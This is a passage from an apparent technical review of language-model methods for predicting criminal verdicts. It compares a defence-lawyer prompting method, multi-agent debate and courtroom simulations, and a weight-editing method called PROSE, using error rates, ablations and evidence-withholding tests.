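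On CAIL, though, removing the lawyer made both error rates worse. FNR was 37.14% without the lawyer, compared with 3.93% for the baseline, so another part of OBJECTION must have caused the increase, perhaps a second judgement at each step or the early exit. Jeong and Lee describe the CAIL ablation as following the same trend as ELAM, which is true of FGR but not of FNR.

The most informative comparison is with a neutral critic, which reviews the first judgement as the lawyer does but is not told to look for doubt. With this critic, FGR stayed above 55% on both datasets, close to the baseline. A second review therefore has little effect by itself, and the verdicts change because the lawyer is instructed to take the defendant's side.

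That instruction works poorly if either the extracted elements or the three steps are removed. Without the elements, OBJECTION acquitted 62.40% of the guilty defendants in ELAM. Without the steps, its accuracy was slightly below 50% on both datasets.

Jeong and Lee also added the lawyer to the fine-tuned LJPIV model, which then acquitted nearly everyone. On ELAM its FGR was 0.40% and its FNR 99.60%, and on CAIL they were 0% and 98.93%. They think LJPIV had already learned to look for signs of innocence and the lawyer amplified that tendency. Another possibility is that the fine-tuning interfered with the new prompts. LJPIV learned to give short answers to three fixed questions, and in two of them "yes" means the defendant should go free, whereas in OBJECTION's first step it means the conduct is an offence.

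### A softer lawyer

Jeong and Lee also tried a milder version of the lawyer, OBJECTION-Soft. Its FGR was 31.07% on CAIL and 31.60% on ELAM, higher than with the standard lawyer but well below the baseline. They don't report its FNR, but its FGR and F1 for guilty verdicts imply an FNR of about 7% on CAIL and 5% on ELAM.

Accuracy would then be about 81% and 82%, better than the standard lawyer on both tests. With 95% of defendants guilty, the CAIL error rates would give accuracy of about 92%, close to the baseline's 94% and far above the standard lawyer's 67%. The softer prompt is therefore associated with a much smaller loss of accuracy when most defendants are guilty. The reason is unclear, because FNR on CAIL was still 37.14% when the lawyer was removed altogether.

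The softer lawyer did much worse on the real Korean acquittals, with an FGR of 58.84% compared with 16.69% for the standard one. A developer who chose the setting by testing on invented acquittals would therefore have picked a poor one for real cases. Jeong and Lee suggest that real acquittals contain subtler clues, which take a more aggressive defence to bring out.

### Real acquittals

The Korean cases come from the Natural Innocent dataset. In each cell, the first figure is for the baseline and the second for OBJECTION. Jeong and Lee did not report FNR for the two commercial models.

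| Model | FGR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.49%, 16.69% | 9.99%, 31.29% | 44%, 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.19%, 29.89% | 1.16%, 36.10% | 43%, 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.73%, 46.39% | 45.08%, 19.05% | 60%, 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.71%, 58.46% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75%, 61.95% | – | – |

The result for Qwen 2.5 is impressive, since always answering "not guilty" would be right 62% of the time on these cases. FGR also fell by a similar proportion at all three legal steps. It dropped from 85.79% to 17.08% where the court had found no offence, often for lack of proof. The lawyer's prompts name specific defences such as self-defence and insanity, and lack of proof is not a defence of that kind. This drop therefore makes it less likely that the lawyer only finds what it has been told to look for.

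Results for the other models were mixed. With a defence lawyer, Llama 3.1 convicted more innocent people but acquitted far fewer guilty ones, and became slightly more accurate overall. GPT-4.1 mini barely changed, although its FGR fell from 40.36% to 21.43% on the invented CAIL acquittals. Its F1 for naming the legal step on which the court had acquitted rose from 0.08 to 0.34, which is still low.

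Jeong and Lee tested whether the reductions in FGR could be due to chance, and found that OBJECTION had a significantly lower FGR in 20 of 27 comparisons with other methods. But the test uses only the innocent defendants, so a system that acquitted everyone would also pass it.

In their error analysis, Qwen 2.5 wrongly acquitted 404 of the 1,291 guilty Korean defendants, 370 of them at the offence step. In about 68% of those 370 cases (roughly 250), the model wrote that the conduct was an offence but then answered "no". Correcting these slips might reduce FNR a great deal. But if the model makes the same slip with innocent defendants, those acquittals are counted as correct, and part of the fall in FGR would be luck.

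The remaining errors look more like the result of giving too much weight to the defence's arguments. In assault cases, the model tended to accept self-defence when both people had been fighting. In fraud cases, it tended to accept an unsupported claim that the defendant had not meant to deceive anyone.

### How easily a lone advocate persuades a model

OBJECTION may work best on small models partly because they are easier to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. They had each model decide a case from the facts and the legal question alone, then gave it an argument for the opposite side. Qwen3-8B changed its decision in 72% to 84% of trials, depending on the settings, and GPT-5.1 in 6% to 19%.

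A changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake in a case that divided the judges. But the results also suggest that small models weigh arguments poorly. When Suttle and Lillis gave the models arguments from both sides and reversed the order, the winner changed in about 30% of trials for Qwen3-8B and about 15% for GPT-5.1.

This fits the contrast between Qwen 2.5, whose FGR fell by 68 points on the Korean cases, and GPT-4.1 mini, whose FGR fell by one point. But it does not fit Llama 3.1, which is also small and whose FGR rose.

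### Ratings by police investigators

Jeong and Lee had serving police investigators rate the defence arguments in 50 randomly chosen Korean cases on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The investigators also rated arguments from a debate method, described below, and did not know which system had written each argument.

| | Debate | OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|
| Legal relevance | 2.64 | 4.16 |
| Strength of the argument | 2.88 | 4.52 |
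| Based on the facts given | 3.64 | 4.86 |
| Resembles a professional legal opinion | 2.32 | 4.12 |

The score for sticking to the facts matters most, because a lawyer that invented evidence could get any defendant acquitted. Arguments about justifications such as self-defence scored a perfect 5 on this measure.

The comparison favours OBJECTION on the last criterion, since only OBJECTION prompts the model for a defence lawyer's opinion. Investigators know criminal cases well but don't usually judge defence arguments, and one of the two authors works for the Korean National Police Agency. The ratings also don't assess the verdicts, so a well-argued defence of a guilty person would score highly even if it led to a wrongful acquittal.

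### Debates between models

Several systems imitate the way a court hears both sides more closely than OBJECTION does. In *Debate-Feedback* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a judge model makes a first prediction, then two other models argue for opposite outcomes and respond to each other. A separately trained model rates how reliable their arguments are. The judge model then predicts again, and the system averages the new prediction with the old one so that one bad debate cannot decide the case.

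With GPT-4o in all the speaking roles, accuracy rose from 64% to 67% at predicting whether the plaintiff or the defendant won on an American dataset, and from 31% to 45% at predicting the law articles in CAIL2018. Most of the gain came from the debate, which alone raised accuracy to 66% and 42%, without the reliability ratings. Neither test includes criminal acquittals.

By their description, the debate method that Jeong and Lee tested is a version of this one in which the debaters get identical prompts. With Qwen 2.5 on the Korean cases, it roughly halved both of the baseline's error rates, to an FGR of 42.95% and an FNR of 5.34%. Its accuracy was 71%, below OBJECTION's 78%. But if 95% of the defendants were guilty, the same error rates would make the debate 93% accurate, the baseline 86% and OBJECTION 69%. A court with few innocent defendants could therefore prefer the debate, even though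 it convicts more than twice as many of them as OBJECTION does.

The debate was unreliable with other models. When it was used, Gemma 2 predicted acquittal for 51% of the guilty Korean defendants and Llama 3.1 for 71%. The debate was also slower, taking 16.1 seconds per CAIL case with Qwen 2.5.

Other experiments confirm that the benefit depends on the model. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three agents with different expert roles discussed whether a Japanese statute supports a given statement. When the agents voted at the end, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 89.4%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 71.9% to 68.5%. Llama's accuracy fell further, to 64.5%, when the agents had to reach a consensus instead. The larger Qwen3-32B did not improve. In another test with Qwen3-8B, adding agents helped slightly, but longer discussions lowered accuracy because the agents began to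 confirm each other's mistakes.

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, used GPT-5-mini as plaintiff, defendant and judge on 1,250 yes-or-no questions, most of them legal. This simulated courtroom, two other group methods and a single model call had average F1 scores within 1.5 points of each other. When the courtroom and the single call disagreed, the courtroom was right 47% of the time, so it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

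### Simulated trials and trained lawyers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate a whole criminal trial in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*. Their system, SimCourt, has a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney, a defendant and a stenographer, who go through five stages from the opening formalities to the defendant's last statement. It starts from the indictment and the evidence, which avoids some of the hindsight in the facts section of a finished judgment.

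On 200 cases, the simulated trial raised accuracy at predicting whether the court granted probation from 50.5% to 73.0%, and whether it imposed a fine from 68.0% to 83.5%. The share of predicted prison terms in the correct statutory range rose only from 87.0% to 88.0%. This makes sense if a defence lawyer mostly brings up mitigating facts, which affect probation more than the statutory range. The gains are in predicting sentences, so they do not show whether the simulated defence would protect an innocent person.

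The lawyers in these systems are ordinary language models assigned that role. *ASP2LJ* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains its lawyers through self-play. GPT-4o generates cases, two lawyer agents argue them, and an evaluator scores every speech for its citations, logic and analysis of the case. The agents then learn to prefer their highest-scoring speeches to their lowest-scoring ones. The generated cases need no verdicts, so this part of the training does not depend on recorded court decisions.

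Chang and colleagues tested the system on 120 rare Chinese cases, some criminal and some civil. It predicted the correct charge in 85.0% of the criminal cases, compared with 82.3% without the lawyers' training and 79.8% without any courtroom argument. Since there were at most 120 criminal cases, the training accounts for at most about three more correct charges. The system predicted 16.1% of prison terms correctly, compared with 43.9% for GPT-4 alone.

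Self-play also rewards a lawyer for arguments the evaluator rates highly, whether or not they lead to the right verdict. In a system like OBJECTION, where the judge receives arguments only from the defence, better-trained lawyers could lower the false guilty rate but raise the false not-guilty rate.

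## Editing a model to correct wrongful guilty verdicts while keeping sound ones

A model that acquits everyone has a false guilty rate of zero, so a lower rate alone is little evidence of a better model. OBJECTION lowered the rate but also acquitted many more guilty defendants. Wang and colleagues therefore test models on two versions of the same case, one that supports the charge and one that does not. A good correction changes the verdict only on the version that does not support the charge. Their method, PROSE (Preservation-Constrained Selective Editing), tries to do this by permanently changing a small part of the model's weights.

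### Pairs that differ in one decisive fact

The CAIL-MC benchmark has 11,478 matched pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. Each pair consists of a description of a real conviction from CAIL2018 and a copy with one decisive fact changed so that the charge fails. The model reads the facts and a charge and answers whether the facts establish that charge, so it does not have to choose the charge itself.

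DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, removed wording that gave away the verdict and then wrote the copies. The charge fails at the offence step in 35.7% of them, at unlawfulness in 17.8% and at culpability in 46.5%. Wang and colleagues used justifications and lack of responsibility wherever a case allowed, because offence elements are easier to alter and would otherwise have dominated the dataset. In the real Korean acquittals that Jeong and Lee collected, by contrast, most charges fail at the offence step.

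Eight master's students in criminal law reviewed 12,564 candidate pairs, with two students judging each pair independently. They disagreed on 1,492, and a law professor decided those. The review removed 1,086 pairs.

A legally sound copy can still contain an obvious cue, as in LJPIV's invented acquittals. For defendants with a mental disorder, the instructions required DeepSeek to state that a psychiatric evaluation had taken place and that the person could not recognise or control their conduct.

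### Repair, retention and safe repair

The test set has 1,150 pairs. Judging from the published scores, Qwen3-8B without any correction accepted the charge in about 54% of the altered copies and rejected it in about 1% of the originals. In 617 pairs, it accepted the charge in both versions. Wang and colleagues calculate three measures on these pairs:

- **Repair** is the share in which the corrected model rejects the charge in the altered copy.
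- **Retention** is the share in which it still accepts the charge in the original.
- **Safe repair** is the share in which it does both.

A model that acquits everyone corrects every wrongful guilty verdict (100% repair) but keeps none of the sound ones (0% retention), so its safe repair is 0%. The uncorrected model also has 0% safe repair, because it has 100% retention but 0% repair.

### How PROSE finds the correction

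A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. PROSE works on the last three positions of the prompt, just before the answer, at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and at layer 20 of GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model. The answer depends on the margin s, which is positive if the model favours "established" and negative if it favours "not established".

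The first step compares the hidden states for the two members of pair i:

qᵢ = the average over the three positions of h(copy) − h(original),

where h is the hidden state. To check that this difference matters, Wang and colleagues took its average over pairs that the model judged correctly and added it to the hidden states of altered copies that the model had wrongly accepted. The margin fell. Subtracting the difference tended to raise the margin, and random changes of the same size had much less effect.

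In a pair that the model gets wrong, the difference is a less reliable guide. PROSE therefore keeps only the part that resembles the differences in correctly judged pairs:

q̂ᵢ = q̄ + UUᵀ(qᵢ − q̄).

Here q̄ is the mean difference in the correct pairs, and the columns of U are the main directions in which those pairs vary around the mean. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives pair i's deviation from the mean in each direction, and multiplying by U converts the result back into a hidden-state vector.

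The second step finds the direction that lowers the altered copy's margin fastest:

gᵢ = −∇s / ‖∇s‖.

The gradient ∇s describes how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state, and dividing by its length ‖∇s‖ leaves only its direction. PROSE mixes q̂ᵢ and gᵢ into one direction, vᵢ, in proportions that Wang and colleagues chose using separate development pairs.

Moving along vᵢ might also weaken sound convictions. To limit this, PROSE calculates the gradients for a sample of sound convictions and reduces the part of vᵢ that overlaps with them:

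aᵢ = vᵢ − PPᵀvᵢ / (1 + ρ).

The columns of P are the main directions of those gradients, PPᵀvᵢ is the overlap, and ρ determines how much of it remains. Setting ρ to 0 removes the whole overlap. When this was tested on Qwen3-8B, the share of wrongly accepted copies that a change in the hidden state could correct fell from 71–83%, depending on the legal step and how the direction was estimated, to 10–20%. The changes that correct wrongful verdicts are thus largely the same as those that weaken sound verdicts. Wang and colleagues set ρ to 4, which removes only a fifth of the overlap.

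PROSE then scales aᵢ to a unit vector uᵢ and searches for the smallest strength βᵢ that makes the copy's margin slightly negative. The target shift is tᵢ = βᵢuᵢ. If no strength below a fixed limit works, PROSE leaves the case out of the next step.

### Making the correction permanent

A new case has no matched copy from which to calculate a shift. PROSE therefore looks for one weight change, ΔW, that produces the target shifts in the training cases and has little effect on other cases. It minimises

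‖ΔW K_F − T_F‖² / n_F + μ‖ΔW‖² + Σₐ (ωₐ / nₐ) ‖ΔW Kₐ‖².

- K_F contains the inputs to the edited weights for the wrongly accepted copies, T_F contains their target shifts, and n_F is the number of columns in each. The first term is therefore small if the edit produces the intended shifts.
- μ sets the penalty for a large weight change.
- Kₐ contains the inputs for a group of cases that the model already judges correctly, and nₐ is its number of columns. The three groups are sound convictions at the same legal step, correctly rejected copies at that step, and correct cases from the other steps. The last term penalises any change to them, with ωₐ setting the weight of each group.

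Suppose one input is high in both the wrongly accepted copies and the sound convictions, while another is high only in the copies. Changing the weight on either input could correct the copies, but the last term favours changing the second weight because that leaves the sound convictions unchanged.

This problem has an exact solution, so PROSE needs no gradual training. It simplifies the solution and limits its size to between 15% and 55% of that of the original weights, depending on the settings. It repeats the procedure for offence, unlawfulness and culpability in turn. PROSE changes only two weight matrices in one layer, and the edited model processes new cases in the ordinary way.

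*Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a method that also converts directions in a model's hidden states into permanent weight changes. Its formula adjusts each component of the model separately.

### Results on the matched pairs

Wang and colleagues also ran OBJECTION and the debate method on the same pairs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | FGR | FNR | Repair | Retention | Safe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
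| Qwen3-8B, PROSE | 91.48% | 8.43% | 8.61% | 85.25% | 90.76% | 76.34% |
| Qwen3-8B, OBJECTION | 75.61% | 10.09% | 38.70% | 89.14% | 61.59% | 53.81% |
| Qwen3-8B, debate | 78.74% | 36.87% | 5.65% | 44.08% | 96.27% | 41.49% |
| GLM-4-9B, PROSE | 87.17% | 15.04% | 10.61% | 67.37% | 94.02% | 62.16% |
| GLM-4-9B, OBJECTION | 68.00% | 7.65% | 56.35% | 88.22% | 45.75% | 36.68% |
| GLM-4-9B, debate | 73.09% | 37.13% | 16.70% | 38.22% | 88.42% | 33.59% |

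OBJECTION repaired more wrongful verdicts than PROSE on both models, but it also changed so many sound ones that its safe repair was much lower than PROSE's.

With Qwen3-8B, PROSE safely repaired 471 of the 617 pairs. The published percentages imply that it still gave both versions the same verdict in 144 of the other 146 pairs, accepting the charge in 89 and rejecting it in 55.

To check that PROSE does more than make the model convict less often, Wang and colleagues compared it with a uniform shift, which subtracts the same number from every margin. They chose the number so that both methods corrected the same share of wrongly accepted copies. With Qwen3-8B, PROSE reversed 8.5% of the sound convictions and the uniform shift reversed 17.5%. With GLM-4-9B, the figures were 7.1% and 24.3%.

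PROSE is therefore more selective than a stricter threshold, though it still pushes both members of a pair towards acquittal. Across the 617 pairs, the margin fell by a median of 0.51 for the altered copies and 0.47 for the originals. PROSE's advantage comes mostly from moving some pairs further than others, whereas a stricter threshold in effect moves every pair by the same amount.

If 95% of defendants were guilty, the uncorrected model would be about 96% accurate at the Qwen3-8B error rates, PROSE 91% and OBJECTION 63%. PROSE would be more accurate than the uncorrected model only if fewer than about 86% were guilty.

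The average also depends on the mix of legal steps. PROSE's safe repair with Qwen3-8B was 83% for culpability, 77% for unlawfulness and 57% for offence. With the mix found in the Korean acquittals, the average would fall from 76% to about 64% for Qwen3-8B, and from 62% to 49% for GLM-4-9B.

### Which safeguards matter

Wang and colleagues removed the two safeguards for sound convictions separately and together. The filter reduces the overlap with sound convictions, and the penalties discourage changes to correctly judged cases.

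| | Qwen3-8B: repair | Retention | Safe repair | GLM-4-9B: repair | Retention | Safe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROSE | 85.25% | 90.76% | 76.34% | 67.37% | 94.02% | 62.16% |
| Without the filter | 40.84% | 99.68% | 40.52% | 68.15% | 93.05% | 62.36% |
| Without the penalties | 70.83% | 41.00% | 21.39% | 99.81% | 2.90% | 2.70% |
| Without either | 62.72% | 50.57% | 25.12% | 99.81% | 3.67% | 3.47% |

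The penalties are essential because, without them, GLM-4-9B rejected the charge in almost every case, which would look like a great success by FGR alone.

The filter's effect is harder to explain. It made almost no difference to GLM-4-9B, and it had the opposite of its intended effect on Qwen3-8B, where removing it raised retention and cut repair by more than half. Wang and colleagues did not retune the other settings after removing each part, so the comparison may exaggerate the filter's value.

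Three successive updates do not always work better than two. With Qwen3-8B, skipping the offence update raised safe repair slightly, to 77.96%, but worsened results on the offence pairs. With GLM-4-9B, skipping it reduced safe repair to 45.95%.

### Withholding the evidence

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training pairs is simpler than PROSE and did far better on the matched test. Its macro-F1 was close to 99 out of 100 with both models, and its safe repair with Qwen3-8B was 96.27%.

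Wang and colleagues then tested whether the models respond to the amount of evidence. They took 70 cases from LeCaRD, a collection made for research on finding similar cases, and 200 from Criminal-S, a collection for predicting charges. Each case has four versions:

- The full version contains all the facts that support the charge.
- A shortened version omits some facts but keeps enough to establish the charge.
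- Another shortened version lacks at least one indispensable fact.
- The last contains only a sentence stating that the defendant is accused of the crime.

The correct answer is "established" for the first two and "not established" for the others, so a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, helped prepare the versions, and reviewers trained in criminal law checked them. Its instructions allowed it to delete incriminating facts but not to add facts in the defendant's favour. None of these texts served as training data.

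Each cell below gives accuracy first, then the FGR. Some figures for the unedited and fine-tuned models are calculated from other published scores.

| | Qwen3-8B, LeCaRD | Qwen3-8B, Criminal-S | GLM-4-9B, LeCaRD | GLM-4-9B, Criminal-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55.7%, 85.0% | 66.9%, 63.0% | 57.5%, 81.4% | 57.8%, 84.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 49.6%, 94.3% | 51.0%, 96.5% | 50.4%, 95.7% | 50.6%, 97.3% |
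| PROSE | 70.4%, 45.7% | 68.4%, 49.5% | 66.8%, 47.9% | 71.9%, 48.8% |
| OBJECTION | 73.6%, 15.0% | 73.4%, 20.5% | 59.6%, 16.4% | 69.4%, 17.0% |
| Debate | 66.8%, 53.6% | 67.9%, 44.3% | 57.9%, 68.6% | 61.1%, 68.8% |

The fine-tuned models accepted the charge almost regardless of the evidence. They were about as accurate as random guessing and worse than the unedited models in all four tests. This had not been apparent from their near-perfect scores on the pairs.

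PROSE did much better, with accuracy between 67% and 72%, but the edited models still accepted the charge in nearly half the texts that did not support it. On Criminal-S, Qwen3-8B edited with PROSE was only 1.5 points more accurate than the unedited model, a difference within the margin of error.

A simple rule that rejects the charge when a text contains only the accusation, and accepts it otherwise, would have an accuracy of 75%, higher than any method in the table, and an FGR of 50%. PROSE behaves somewhat like this rule. On Criminal-S, its average margin was negative for texts with only the accusation but slightly positive for texts that lacked an indispensable fact. It is therefore better at rejecting charges when there is no evidence than when there is too little.

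### Why fine-tuning failed to transfer

Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's failure to reject bare accusations does not depend on unfamiliar cases. The evidence test uses cases from other collections, which might have confused the fine-tuned models, but this model accepted all 1,150 bare accusations taken from CAIL-MC's own test cases. It accepted the charge in 99.0% of the same cases with full facts. PROSE accepted the charge in 10.3% of the bare accusations and 86.1% of the texts with full facts, while the unedited model accepted it in 93.8% and 97.7%.

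A stricter threshold did not help either. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold until the fine-tuned model accepted only 12.5% of the bare accusations, the model also rejected 81% of the texts with full facts. Its FNR on the matched pairs rose from 0.26% to 52.61%. On average, its margin was higher for a bare accusation than for the full facts, the reverse of what it should be.

The training pairs probably explain this. As in LJPIV, the charge fails because of a stated fact, not because evidence is missing. A model can therefore judge nearly all of the pairs correctly by accepting the charge unless it finds a fact that defeats it. A bare accusation contains no such fact, so a model using this rule would accept the charge.

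Joshi and He (2021) report in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on minimally edited pairs teaches a model to use the features the editors changed, but can keep it from learning useful features they left unchanged. It can also strengthen spurious signals already in the data. In CAIL-MC, one useful feature the editors left unchanged is the sufficiency of the evidence.

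Models also learned shortcuts in other experiments that trained them on altered facts or on the final label alone. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), a model fine-tuned on questions with counterfactual premises soon learned to repeat the name in the premise. It learned a control task perfectly, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged it. The reinforcement learning experiment by Lu and colleagues rewarded only the label and its format. Qwen3-8B's F1 for cases with no crime or no liability fell from 0.33 to 0.16 when such cases made up 55% of the training set.

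PROSE uses the same pairs as fine-tuning but has less freedom to learn a shortcut, because it makes a restricted change to one layer, while fine-tuning adjusted 43.6 million added parameters across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Much of PROSE's improvement on bare accusations comes from its general push towards acquittal. With the uniform shift, the model accepted 0.2% of bare accusations, fewer than with PROSE, but it rejected 31% of the texts with full facts, compared with 14% with PROSE.

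### Other methods on the same benchmark

With Qwen3-8B, OBJECTION beat PROSE on both evidence tests, by 3.2 points on LeCaRD and 5.0 on Criminal-S. Its FGR was 15.0% and 20.5%, so it must have rejected most of the texts that lacked an indispensable fact, which PROSE often failed to do. The tradeoff was an FNR of 37.86% and 32.75%, compared with about 14% for PROSE. With GLM-4-9B, PROSE was more accurate on both collections.

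The comparison may understate what OBJECTION can do. Wang and colleagues used base versions of both models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. OBJECTION depends on a model following instructions to play a judge and a lawyer, and Jeong and Lee tested it on instruction-tuned models. PROSE also had thousands of training pairs from the same benchmark, while OBJECTION had none.

Wang and colleagues retrained LJPIV on the CAIL-MC pairs, but it had lower safe repair than PROSE with both models. With Qwen3-8B, its average margin distinguished bare accusations from full facts in the CAIL-MC cases. On Criminal-S, however, it tended to reject even fully supported charges, so what it had learned about evidence did not carry over to that collection.

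They also adapted two general editing methods. MEMIT changes many stored facts at once by finding new target values and fitting a weight change to them. AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to keep the outputs for protected inputs unchanged. With Qwen3-8B on Criminal-S, MEMIT wrongly accepted 46.25% of the unsupported charges and wrongly rejected 81.00% of the supported ones. AlphaEdit wrongly accepted 77.75% and wrongly rejected 47.25%, so both methods did worse than guessing.

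Correcting a model's verdict may be harder than changing a fact it has stored, such as the capital of a country, because the right verdict depends on the whole case. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports similar difficulty in editing a model to evaluate things as a particular expert does. Editing could produce small shifts, but it often worked poorly when the expert's behaviour was far from the model's own.

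PROSE takes little computing time. Calculating the edit took 1.1 hours for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 hours for GLM-4-9B on a single consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning and LJPIV took between 3.1 and 8.1 times as long. The edited model then answers each case in one pass, whereas LJPIV takes two to three times as long because it runs a separate query for each legal step. OBJECTION and the other methods that add reasoning at prediction time need no training, but they took between 47 and 467 times as long per case.

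None of these tests includes a real acquittal. All the cases are Chinese, and language models helped write the altered copies and remove the evidence. The labels cover only whether the text supports the charge, not whether the evidence is credible. The prosecutors' decisions that Lu and colleagues collected would be a harder test. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B had an F1 of only 0.34 on the cases dropped for insufficient evidence, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wang and colleagues edited only two mid-sized models, and stronger ones may produce fewer wrongful verdicts to correct.
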